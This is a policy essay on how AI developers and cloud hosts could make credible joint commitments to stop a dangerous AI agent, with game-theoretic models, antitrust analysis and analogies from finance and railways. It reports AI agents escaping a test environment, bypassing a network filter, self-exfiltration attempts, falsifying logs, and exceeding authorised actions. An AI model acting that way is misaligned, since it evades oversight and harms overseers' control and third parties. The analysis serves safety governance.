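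Anthropic has shown signs of taking its safety policy seriously, though the promises it kept were easy to keep compared with a promise to pause. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage for every clearly more capable model, and it did so for Claude Opus 4.6. In 2024 it disclosed that it had completed a set of safety tests three days late. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, which it said would avoid rushed work. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now regard all such commitments by AI companies as worthless, but that view goes too far.

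Other developers' records are mixed too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing the model and its test results, although it had promised to share those results. Grok 4 also exceeded the limits on cyberattack capability in an early draft of xAI's safety framework, and the final framework, published the following month, no longer contained those limits. Six companies that had pledged at Seoul to publish a framework had not done so.

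A developer that paused indefinitely could lose its place in the market, whereas the hypothetical host would lose $20 million. Anthropic's reversal is therefore strong evidence against relying on a policy its maker can rewrite, but weaker evidence that a host would refuse to switch off a server. If the host had made its promise in a contract, it would at least need the other parties' consent to change it.

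### A model caught trying to escape

Suppose a developer catches its own model trying to copy itself out of the company's computers. Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* considers it plausible that developers would adopt a policy of no longer using such a model. But in a 2024 essay, Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood, argued that developers might well keep using it. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* considers how a developer could reduce the danger while knowingly deploying a model that schemes against it.

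The formula gives some reason to take Shlegeris's prediction seriously. If the model already does much of the company's work, c is very large. Most of the harm from an escape would fall on other people, so s is small. If the attempt took place inside the company, outsiders might never hear of it, which makes d small as well. The evidence may also be ambiguous, and staff who want to keep the model can say that it was confused or was imitating a story.

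In July 2026 OpenAI moved to contain its agents on the day it found that they were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face. This counts somewhat against Shlegeris's prediction. But the agents were part of a test and had no customers, so OpenAI lost little by stopping them, and Hugging Face had already made the attack public.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's later decisions are the best evidence that a developer will make a substantial sacrifice for safety without being ordered to. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyberattack capability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI also spent two weeks without running the training meant to prepare its latest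 models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

These pauses are roughly what OpenAI had promised in its framework, which, as Stelling and colleagues note, committed it to "halt further development" at critical levels of capability. But OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were good enough. It classified Astra as critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, limiting the most powerful cyber tools to a small group. The August pauses delayed a product by some weeks and took nothing away from existing customers.

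The September pause followed a smaller incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a pause in "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. As worded, the announcement covered running models as well as training them, but the press described it as a pause in training, and these reports do not describe customers losing a service they were paying for.

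OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is the most impressive of the decisions, because a finished model could have started earning money within weeks. But no customer had yet built a business on it, and OpenAI could keep selling the earlier Astra. Withdrawing that earlier model would have meant refunds, broken software and angry customers.

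All these decisions came soon after a highly publicised attack, when another incident would have been unusually damaging to OpenAI. They show that a developer can be willing to lose time and future sales when people are watching closely, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do with less public attention.

The closest case involving a product already on sale is Fable 5, and it is less encouraging because Anthropic withdrew the model only under a legal order. But Anthropic had never promised to withdraw a model on request, and the evidence of danger was weak. There is still no clear example of a developer that promised to withdraw a profitable product, received good evidence of danger, and then had to decide whether to keep its promise. There is even less evidence about hosts, since nearly all the prominent pledges and pauses have come from developers.

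### What developers have put in writing

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. Two criteria are especially relevant to stopping a system. The first is whether the company has defined procedures for escalating an incident. The second is whether it would pause development or deployment when its safeguards are inadequate, and has a process for withdrawing a model already in use.

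| Company | Escalation procedures | Policy on halting |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 75% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% |
| xAI | 50% | 50% |
| G42 | 50% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 50% |
| Amazon | 25% | 25% |
| Magic | 25% | 25% |
| Meta | 10% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 10% |
| Naver | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% |

A framework scores 25 per cent if it covers a subject only partially and 75 per cent if it covers it well with minor gaps. NVIDIA did best on escalation because it promises regular safety drills to test its emergency plans. Anthropic had committed to procedures for pausing training, responding to security incidents and restricting access. xAI described its responses in more detail, but left itself discretion at each step. For instance, it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable".

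No company scored above 50 per cent for its policy on halting. OpenAI's framework did not address withdrawing a model already in use, and Anthropic's mentioned it as a last resort. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also run three of the largest cloud services, scored 25, 0 and 0 per cent on escalation. Their frameworks cover their own models, so these scores don't measure how they would handle what customers run on their servers. Still, a company that hasn't published a procedure for its own models is unlikely to have published one for a customer's.

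Senior executives, who also answer for the company's revenue, usually make the final decision. OpenAI's framework makes its leadership responsible for accepting any remaining risk, although the board can reverse the decision. Only Anthropic had a clearly described role for an executive in charge of risk, but the chief executive shared the final decision.

The scores are for documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. They also involve judgement, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that scored comparatively well. But published wording matters for credibility, because outsiders can't hold a company to a procedure they have never seen. California now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Even if detection were certain, the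 maximum fine would cover only a fourteenth of the invented host's shortfall.

Two companies weakened their frameworks while the study was under way. In February 2025 xAI promised to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, but by August it had changed this to say that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind's framework had named three internal councils that oversaw its decisions, but the revised version refers only to an "appropriate governance function". Neither company clearly explained why. The scores in the table reflect these changes.

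Anthropic's scores are out of date because they rest on its May 2025 policy. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge to pause, and its list of governance commitments does not include incident procedures. Anthropic may cover these in the separate compliance framework it published in December 2025. It revised the main policy three more times between April and May 2026, but according to its own summaries, none of these revisions restored the pledge.

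OpenAI has also changed its practice. Its 30-minute rule for unexplained alarms is far more specific than the framework for which it scored 25 per cent on escalation. The rule would be a more credible commitment if OpenAI published it in full and let an outside auditor check how often staff followed it.

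## Whether one party's promise depends on the others

A host may be willing to stop the freight company's agent but doubt that this would achieve anything, because the agent may carry on at another host. The first host would then have paid refunds for nothing and might lose customers to the second. Each host therefore gains less from stopping the agent if it doubts that the others will stop it too. This doubt weakens promises that hosts make separately, and the case for a joint agreement starts from it.

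The first step of this argument is true only of some agents. To carry on elsewhere, an agent needs a second host that offers its model or one about as good, and a way to pay for it. A second host is easy enough to find when several cloud companies sell the same model, as they did with Fable 5. But OpenAI itself was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. They had escaped from its test environment, but OpenAI moved to contain them once it found that they were probably responsible for the attack. A promise from OpenAI to stop them would have been just as valuable without promises from other companies.

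The host certainly loses something by stopping the agent, but it may not lose many customers. If the agent really was breaking into the hauliers' computers, the freight company will probably be grateful. Customers are more likely to leave if they lost service because of a false alarm, or because they shared a server with the agent. A joint stop would lead fewer of them to leave, since they couldn't avoid it by moving to a rival.

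A host that doubts the others will stop the agent may expect to gain less from stopping it too, depending on whether the agent can do the same damage from the remaining hosts. If the agent can do all its damage from any one host, stopping it at 19 hosts out of 20 prevents nothing, which is the weakest-link problem. But if 20 copies of the agent each attack different hauliers and none can take over another's work, each host that stops its copy prevents a twentieth of the harm, whatever the others do. The argument for joint action is therefore strongest for an agent that can move freely between hosts.

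### Twenty hosts that must all act

Suppose 20 hosts offer the model and the agent can move among them, so all 20 have to act to stop it. If each host has a 95 per cent chance of acting, independently of the others, the chance that all of them act is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. If each is 99 per cent reliable, the chance is about 82 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of stopping the agent, the parties would need every host to be about 99.7 per cent reliable, which is a lot to expect of staff working overnight.

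With only four hosts, each 95 per cent likely to comply, the chance that all four comply is 81 per cent. A developer could therefore raise that chance as much by licensing its model to fewer hosts as by making each host more dependable.

Independence is a strong assumption, because hosts may fail together if they all receive the same unconvincing evidence or use the same faulty software. If their failures coincided perfectly, all 20 would act in 95 per cent of cases. The calculations are most accurate for unrelated failures, such as an unanswered telephone at one company and a broken control at another.

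### When trust is enough

Each host's reliability also depends on what it expects the others to do. The one-party condition compared a host's cost of stopping with its own share of the avoidable harm, plus any expected penalty. This example leaves out the penalty and keeps the invented figures: $2 billion of avoidable harm, a 30 per cent chance that the danger is real, and a cost of $20 million to each host that stops. For simplicity, it assumes that stopping costs nobody else anything. If all 20 hosts stop, they pay $400 million between them and avoid an average of $600 million of harm, so a joint stop is worthwhile overall.

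If 1 per cent of the harm would fall on each host, stopping would again cost each one $20 million and save it only $6 million on average, even if all the others were certain to act. Refusing is therefore the better choice for each host, whatever it expects the others to do. This is the central feature of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by refusing to cooperate, although all would be better off if everybody cooperated. The second half of that definition fits only loosely here, because if all 20 hosts stopped, each would be $14 million worse off, and the hauliers and other victims would gain.

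If each host would bear 5 per cent of the harm, success saves it $30 million, so stopping is worthwhile if all the others stop too. But the host spends its $20 million whether or not the others stop, and it saves the $30 million only if they all do. The chance that all the others stop must therefore be at least two-thirds, so each of the other 19 must be about 98 per cent likely to stop. With only three hosts, 82 per cent would be enough.

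Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but a hunter who doubts the others will stay does better to chase a hare. Similarly, each host stops if it expects the others to stop and refuses if it expects them to refuse. The hosts can therefore get stuck refusing even though each would prefer that they all stop.

Assurance, meaning good evidence that the others will act, solves the stag hunt because only doubt about the others holds the hosts back. It doesn't help when each host bears 1 per cent of the harm, because a host that is completely sure of the others still loses $14 million by joining them. That host needs a penalty for refusing, a payment for joining or a cheaper way to stop the agent. Penalties also help in the stag hunt. With an expected penalty of $10 million for refusing, a host would need the others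 to be only about 94 per cent reliable.

A true prisoner's dilemma arises if each host again bears 5 per cent of the harm but each stop prevents a twentieth of it regardless of what the others do. A single stop is then worth an average of $30 million to all the hosts together, but only $1.5 million to the host that stops. Each host would be $10 million better off if all 20 stopped, but would do better still if only the other 19 did. The table shows a host's average gain or loss compared with a situation in which nobody stops.

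| Invented case | It stops and so do the other 19 | It stops alone | It refuses and the other 19 stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% share of harm, all must act | −$14 million | −$20 million | $0 |
| 5% share of harm, all must act | +$10 million | −$20 million | $0 |
| 5% share of harm, each stop prevents a twentieth | +$10 million | −$18.5 million | +$28.5 million |

If each of 20 hosts bears 5 per cent of the harm, the hosts together bear all of it, which is hard to believe when the victims are hauliers. The situation becomes a stag hunt only when each host's share reaches 3.3 per cent, which still puts two-thirds of the harm on the hosts. Unless courts make hosts pay for the damage, a complete stop is therefore probably closer to the case that assurance can't solve.

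The narrow restriction is more promising. Suppose each host can block the agent's connections for $1 million, and blocking by all 20 would prevent half the harm. A host that bears only 1 per cent of the harm then saves an average of $3 million. This is also a stag hunt, but an easier one, because blocking is worthwhile for a host if each of the others is only about 94 per cent likely to act. Hosts might therefore keep a joint promise to restrict an agent out of mutual trust alone, whereas a joint promise to switch it off would usually need penalties or payments as well.

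### When one company could do it alone

A party's promise doesn't need to depend on the others if that party holds the only control point. In the invented case of the agent on leased machines, the data-centre operator can end the incident alone, so refusing to promise anything until 19 other operators had signed would be an excuse.

Sometimes any one of several companies could stop an agent. The freight company's agent might depend on one host, one payment firm and one network operator. More promises then make success more likely, the reverse of what happens with 20 hosts that must all act. If each of the three companies independently has an 80 per cent chance of acting, the chance that at least one acts is more than 99 per cent.

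That sum assumes that each company is as willing to act when others could do it as when it is alone. In practice, each may leave the job of stopping the agent to the others, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Suppose it again costs $20 million to stop the agent, and doing so saves each company an average of $30 million, whoever does it. A company that knows it is the only one able to act will do so and gain $10 million, but if there are two companies, each would prefer the other to pay.

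If the companies can't talk, the stable pattern is for each to act just often enough that the other gains as much on average from acting as from waiting. Acting brings a sure gain of $10 million, while waiting brings $30 million only if the other company acts, so the average gains are equal when the other acts with a probability of one-third. The chance that neither acts is then two-thirds times two-thirds, or 44 per cent. With 20 companies, each acts only about 2 per cent of the time and the chance that nobody does rises to 65 per cent. Real staff may well assume that somebody better placed is already dealing with the problem, even though they don't calculate like this.

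The remedy is to name one company to act first and set a time limit after which the next takes over, as the freight company's procedure does. The first company then knows that no other company will act for it before the limit expires. In this example it needs no penalty, because it gains $10 million by acting. A warning sent to several companies at once should also specify whose turn it is.

### Partial stops, waiting and false alarms

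One host's stop can be worth making even if the agent can move to another host, because the agent may need time to move. Suppose the invented $2 billion of harm builds up evenly over ten hours, and the stop forces the agent to spend an hour establishing itself elsewhere. If the hauliers use that hour to change some of their passwords and so prevent an hour's worth of harm, the stop is worth an average of $60 million at a 30 per cent chance of danger, which is three times its cost to the host.

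This is a serious objection to the idea that a lone promise is worthless, but it gives the host little reason to keep one. A host that bears 1 per cent of the harm saves only $600,000 by causing the delay. And if nobody uses the delay to change a password or warn the next host, the same damage happens an hour later.

A joint rule can also make matters worse by delaying parties that would have acted alone. Suppose no host may stop the agent until all 20 have approved. If each host independently has a 95 per cent chance of replying in time, all 20 approvals arrive in time in only 36 per cent of cases, so the agreement has moved the weakest-link problem from the servers to the decision. A majority vote would almost always get enough replies. Better still, the hosts could promise in advance to act on a defined trigger, without a vote, and each could keep the right to stop earlier on its own.

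When hosts share a trigger, one host's mistake can spread to all of them. Stopping a harmless agent has a hypothetical cost of $20 million at one host, or $400 million at all 20. False alarms also become more frequent if any member can raise one. If each of the 20 hosts raises one every 20 years, the group will have about one a year. This is a strong argument for letting a shared warning trigger only the narrow restriction, which would cost the 20 hosts $20 million in total. A complete stop at every host should require a second, independent piece of evidence.

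### Agreements that start when enough have joined

A conditional commitment spares a host the risk of acting alone. An assurance contract combines many such promises in one document, which binds all the companies that sign it once a stated minimum number have joined, and not before. Some crowdfunding sites work this way, charging backers only if a project reaches its target.

Each party's promise should depend on the others having signed, not on their having acted. If each of 20 hosts may wait until it sees the others stop, they can all wait while the agent keeps running. Outsiders also find it hard to check a condition that depends on rivals' conduct. For example, since Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, outsiders have had to assess its competitors before they can tell whether it has promised to delay a model.

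If an agent can use any of 20 hosts, a minimum of fewer than 20 signatories would not work, because the agent could move to a host that hadn't signed. But a minimum of 20 gives every host a veto, and the last to sign could demand payment from the rest. It would be more sensible to base the minimum on what the agent needs. For a large model, this might mean every host with enough specialised chips to run it, rather than every company that owns a server. The developer could then refuse to supply the model to any new host that hadn't joined.

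A smaller agreement can work if each stop prevents its own share of the harm. In the last row of the table, every stop is worth $1.5 million to each host. If 14 hosts stop, each of them gains $21 million at a cost of $20 million. If only 13 stop, each gains $19.5 million, which is less than the cost. With the minimum set at 14, the agreement would collapse if one of the 14 withdrew before the contract took effect, so each has a reason to stay. The other six have no reason to join, since they get the same $21 million without paying for a stop.

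Setting the minimum at 20 would make every signature decisive and raise each host's net gain to $10 million, but a single refusal would leave them all with no gain. With either minimum, the contract also needs penalties once it is in force, because each member could still save money by breaking it. No minimum helps if each host bears only 1 per cent of the harm and all of them must act. They would lose money even with full membership, so they would sign only if somebody else, such as the developer, paid them.

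### The 2023 proposal for coordinated pausing

One of the most detailed proposals for joint commitments, *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), applies to developers and mostly to models they have not yet released. It suggests that developers of the most capable models test them for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons. A developer whose model failed would stop training and releasing that model and similar ones. The other developers would be told and would also pause work on similar models. Everyone would resume only after the first developer had investigated the failure, improved its safeguards and reached a safety threshold.

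The scheme also affects running systems, because developers would restrict access to similar models that customers were already using. One company's test result could therefore interrupt another company's service. Alaga and Schuett did not define how similar two models had to be or what result would count as a failure, and both would be hard to settle in the middle of an incident. They considered four versions:

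| Version | What holds developers to it | Who monitors it | A main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Whistleblowers and the public | Developers can ignore the pressure |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with penalties | The other developers | A developer may pay the penalty and carry on |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | The auditor | Developers may not trust one auditor with so much power |
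| Legal requirement | Legislation | A regulator | Lawmakers have to pass it |

They thought the auditor offered the best balance between what would be good for society and what developers might accept. A pause could cost a developer millions or billions of dollars, so they expected developers to submit to the auditor only if their main competitors did too. This conditional commitment suggests that the developers are in something like a stag hunt. But if a developer would profit by continuing while its rivals paused, it is in a prisoner's dilemma, and the auditor would need some way to punish developers that continued.

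Alaga and Schuett also warned that a developer behind its rivals might want to trigger a pause so that it could catch up. A host has a similar reason to raise an alarm about a competitor's best customer. The temptation is smaller in a stop procedure because it restricts one system for hours or days, whereas a pause restricts a whole class of models for as long as an investigation takes.

The two saw competition law as a particular obstacle, since rival companies would be agreeing to produce less. They imagined developers could avoid it by making separate agreements with a third party, such as the Frontier Model Forum, but they left the legal analysis to specialists.

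A recent case about hotel prices gives some reason to doubt this solution. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that in July a US appeals court revived a claim that casino hotels in Atlantic City had used the same pricing software to fix room rates. The hotels allegedly knew that their competitors were also giving the software private data. Another appeals court had rejected a similar claim about Las Vegas the year before. Neither case was about safety, and nobody has yet proved the Atlantic City claim. But hosts can't assume that an agreement is lawful just because they all made it with an intermediary.

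### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act is the main US law against agreements that restrict competition. Courts treat some of these agreements as illegal whatever their purpose, and judge others by the "rule of reason", which compares an agreement's harm to competition with its benefits. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), even a coordinated limit on early access to new models might be illegal whatever its purpose. Public safety is also a weak defence under the rule of reason, because courts mainly count benefits to competition.

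The risk depends on who agrees to what. The freight company is a customer of its host and the developer, so a stop procedure among the three should raise few concerns. An agreement among twenty rival hosts to refuse the same customer is riskier, since a court might regard it as a boycott.

Sharing a warning carries less antitrust risk than agreeing to act on it. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce competition law, declared that companies could normally share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that incident reports and information about vulnerabilities in AI models are similar, but that discussions of release dates or deployment conditions are closer to the legal limit. The hosts could probably share a description of the agent's attack on the hauliers. A promise by all the hosts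 to cut the agent off is harder to classify, although it is much narrower than a promise to slow down AI development.

Fear of antitrust law already limits cooperation between AI developers. US developers accuse Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. According to testimony by the head of the Frontier Model Forum, cited in Just Security, the Forum's members had cautiously discussed how to identify distillation, but antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. Under similar limits, developers planning a stop procedure would be able to agree on the warning but not on who switches off the server. The article's writers helped draft a proposal for an antitrust exemption and support the bill now before Congress, so they have reason to stress the problem. Rivals may also use antitrust law as an excuse to avoid cooperation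 they didn't want anyway.

The question became prominent on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to slow down together. He wanted the government to grant a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that sought both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thought they were asking for protection from new competitors. OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and its chief lobbyist thought the talks needed no waiver.

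Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open to the idea. According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, he said the government was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He offered to meet any developer with a concern, but none had asked. By early October, AI companies had sought a broad exemption from Congress and regulators that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

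Private lawsuits are a separate danger. On 18 September, subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI illegally agreed to slow AI development. Legal 500 reports that the complaint relies on Amodei's public proposal and on other executives' endorsements of it. The claim may fail, but it complicates conditional commitments, because hosts in a stag hunt need to know what their rivals will do. The most obvious way to find out is for each to announce its plans, but lawyers advise competitors to keep making their decisions independently.

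Most antitrust experts who answered a survey for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name its respondents. Several favoured business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Just Security objects that the letters often take months and don't protect companies from private plaintiffs or claims under state law. Companies that write a stop procedure in advance have time to wait for a letter, though they wouldn't in the middle of an incident. The lack of protection from private lawsuits is therefore the more serious weakness.

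The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would provide some of that protection. It would let companies agree to limit the deployment or use of an AI system if their sole purpose was to reduce certain security risks, including the risk that a system will substantially reduce people's ability to control it or shut it down. An agent that falsified its logs to keep running might qualify as such a risk, but one that only changed hauliers' prices probably would not.

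Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before they acted, describing the specific risk and the restriction they planned. The bill requires no approval and sets no waiting period, so in an emergency an email might be enough. It is less clear whether the hosts could give notice once, when they signed their procedure, or would have to do so during every incident. In court, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith. A judge could still stop them if the government showed that their agreement was likely to increase risks overall.

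The bill is not law. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence legislation earlier in the year, but negotiations on the legislation had not finished at that point. Until Congress passes such an exemption, the safest joint procedure is probably for the hosts to share technical warnings, commit to their customers and the developer in separate contracts, and ask the Justice Department to review the whole arrangement.

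European competition law also applies to agreements about safety and quality. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* notes that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Hosts could make the same mistake by agreeing that none of them would stop an agent until a shared trigger was met. Their agreement should set the latest point at which each host must act and leave them all free to act sooner.

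## Standing stop agreements in other industries

Competing stock exchanges in the United States all suspend trading when American share prices fall far enough in a day, although any one of them could earn extra fees by staying open while the rest closed. They do so under rules approved by a regulator, and that approval probably also protects them from antitrust claims better than a private agreement would protect the freight company's hosts.

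### Market-wide trading halts

US stock exchanges introduced their first rules for halting trading across the market in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index of leading shares lost 22.6 per cent in one day. The current rules apply when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls from the previous day's close. A fall of 7 per cent halts trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13 per cent halts it for another 15, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. Fifteen exchanges and FINRA, which oversees brokers, adopted this version in 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves the rules, and an exchange that ignored them would be breaking federal law.

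This version had its first real use on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from trading firms, reconstructs each halt. A computer recalculates the index every second, and a central data system alerts the exchanges when the index crosses a threshold. On 16 March that happened one second after the market opened. Before each halt, the New York Stock Exchange had started a conference call with the other exchanges and the regulators, and the call stayed open until trading resumed. More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading promptly, and every company in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the halt ending.

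Some other markets were slower to halt. About 5,000 options trades went through after the four halts had begun, and the exchanges cancelled them. CME, which runs the main market in futures on the index, did not receive the data feed. Its staff listened to the conference call and halted trading by hand, about a minute late. About 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime, and CME let those trades stand. The delay did little harm here, but a minute might be long enough for an AI agent to start work on another host.

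The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market. But the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), the order that made the rules permanent, found the evidence of a calming effect "not conclusive", though the halts did not appear to have done any harm. The March 2020 halts are therefore good evidence that many rivals can stop within seconds of one another, but weaker evidence that stopping helped.

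A clear trigger can also be badly set, and stock exchanges took decades to settle on theirs. In October 1997 the threshold was a fixed number of points, which by then amounted to a fall of only 4.5 per cent. The market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading halted, prices fell further when it resumed, and a second halt closed the market early. The exchanges then raised the first threshold to 10 per cent. In May 2010 the market dropped about 9 per cent in minutes, with some shares briefly selling for a penny, and then rebounded without a halt. Even a 10 per cent fall would not have triggered one, because that threshold stopped applying at 2:30 p.m., just before the crash. The exchanges later lowered the threshold to 7 per cent and extended its hours. The parties to an AI stop procedure should expect to revise their triggers too, and they have far fewer incidents to learn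 from.

Rehearsals have exposed other faults without an actual trading halt. While preparing for a test in 2019, the US stock exchanges discovered that they had different plans for reopening on the morning after a 20 per cent fall in the market. They agreed on a single method in March 2020. Under the rules the SEC made permanent, the New York exchange must join every industry-wide test, and the exchanges must report on any halt within six months.

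### Warning the trains behind

CME was late because it learned of each halt by telephone. On a railway, a late warning can cause a collision. Perez treats the railway as the classic example of a "networked stop", in which stopping one machine changes what the others can safely do. Signals normally allow only one train at a time into each stretch of line, but a breakdown may prevent the signals from warning the train behind.

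Under the 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway, the guard at the rear of a stopped train had to warn the next train. He had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box first, and fix small explosive charges to the rail along the way. When the next train's wheels set them off, its driver had to stop and then proceed with caution. If the driver received no further signal, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal. Drivers, guards and gatekeepers all carried the charges on duty, so whoever found an obstruction could give the warning without asking permission.

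As trains got faster, the guard could no longer walk far enough to warn other trains in time. Crews now call the signaller or clip a wire across both rails. The wire makes the signalling system treat that stretch as occupied and turn its signals to danger, without anyone having to decide. Similarly, when one host blocks an agent, a stop procedure could automatically alert every other host that runs the same model.

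The person who raises the alarm also needs an answer. When a passenger on a modern train pulls the alarm between stations, the train keeps moving and the driver decides where to stop, since a platform is usually safer than a tunnel. At Holland Park station on the London Underground in 2013, smoke filled a carriage, and passengers who had pulled the alarm saw no response. About 13 of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. In 2023 about 100 people left a train at Clapham Common in much the same way. A haulier who reports the freight company's agent and hears nothing might also do something drastic, such as cutting off all the company's systems, and the ten-minute limit for a reply helps reduce that risk.

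Railways can treat a missing signal as a sign of danger because a needless stop delays a train by a few minutes, provided the drivers of the trains behind it know it has stopped. That rule would suit the narrow restriction on the freight company's agent, but not the complete stop, which costs $50 million in the invented case.

### The banks that agreed to wait

In some emergencies, the parties need to hold back rather than act. Large banks trade huge numbers of derivatives, which are contracts whose payments depend on something else, such as an interest rate. If a bank fails, its trading partners usually have the right to end their contracts immediately and sell the assets it pledged as security. Getting out early protects each partner, but if they all do it at once, the forced sales push prices down, which can bring down other firms and leave everyone worse off.

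When Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, many of its partners rushed to end their contracts with it. The Federal Reserve Board's *Restrictions on Qualified Financial Contracts of Systemically Important US Banking Organizations* (2017) calls this rush a key driver of the disruption that followed. Partners who owed Lehman money typically kept their contracts but stopped paying, which left less cash for its other creditors.

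Several countries then passed laws that make trading partners wait while the authorities deal with a failing bank. But foreign law governs many of the contracts, and a foreign court might not respect the delay. In November 2013, regulators from five countries asked the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body, to write the delay into the contracts themselves. Eighteen of the world's largest dealers signed the resulting protocol a year later.

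When officials put a bank into "resolution", the process for managing its failure, signatories must respect the delay imposed by the bank's home country, whatever law governs their contract. The protocol hardly needs a penalty, because a court can treat an early exit as if it had never happened. The signatory would have no contractual right to leave and would still owe its payments. The hosts' promise is harder to enforce in this way, because a court can't retrospectively switch off a server.

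Signing was voluntary at first, but there was some pressure to sign. ISDA (2014) acknowledged at the launch that regulators had already committed to writing rules that would encourage wider use. ISDA (2015) then announced a revised protocol, with 21 banking groups taking part, that added other kinds of financing. ISDA did not expect investment funds and other customers to join, because they would have been accepting delays under many countries' laws, including some that no regulation yet required. It planned a separate protocol for them, tied to the regulations as they were introduced.

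The 2017 rule dealt with most of this gap by generally barring the biggest banks from entering into these contracts unless the other side accepts the delay. A fund could still refuse, but it would have trouble trading with the banks it was most likely to need. By November 2024, ISDA listed 400 parties to the 2015 protocol, though each is a separate legal entity and one banking group can account for several.

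The delay has had some use in practice. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it was too small for the American rule to cover it automatically. According to JD Supra's *Silicon Valley Bank Receivership FAQ*, a special designation on Sunday 12 March brought it within the rule. Customers could still end a contract if the temporary bank that took over missed a payment and did not correct this in time. This tested domestic law, not the protocol's promise to respect other countries' laws.

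Credit Suisse, which collapsed the same month, could have been that test. The Swiss authorities had prepared a resolution that would have left the bank with core capital of about 44 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, and foreign regulators had confirmed that they were ready to support it. But the Swiss doubted that this would restore confidence, and arranged a sale to the rival bank UBS instead. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, reviewed its own standards in *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) and defended the international framework on the grounds that the Swiss could have used resolution if they had wanted to. But the episode could also mean that officials are reluctant to use an untried procedure in a crisis, even after a decade of planning. That is one reason to use a shared stop procedure first on small incidents, where a mistake would do little harm.

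### Videos of attacks

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism relies much more on goodwill. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded it in 2017, and it created its Content Incident Protocol in response to the shootings at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019. The gunman broadcast the attack live on Facebook. The company removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours and found more than 800 visibly different versions, because people kept editing it.

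The protocol applies when an attacker or accomplice has filmed a killing or attempted killing and the footage is spreading online. The forum declares an incident, and members share "hashes", digital fingerprints that let other platforms recognise the same file. Each company then decides under its own rules whether to remove the video. Members have promised to share information rather than to act together, and the forum cannot fine a member that does nothing.

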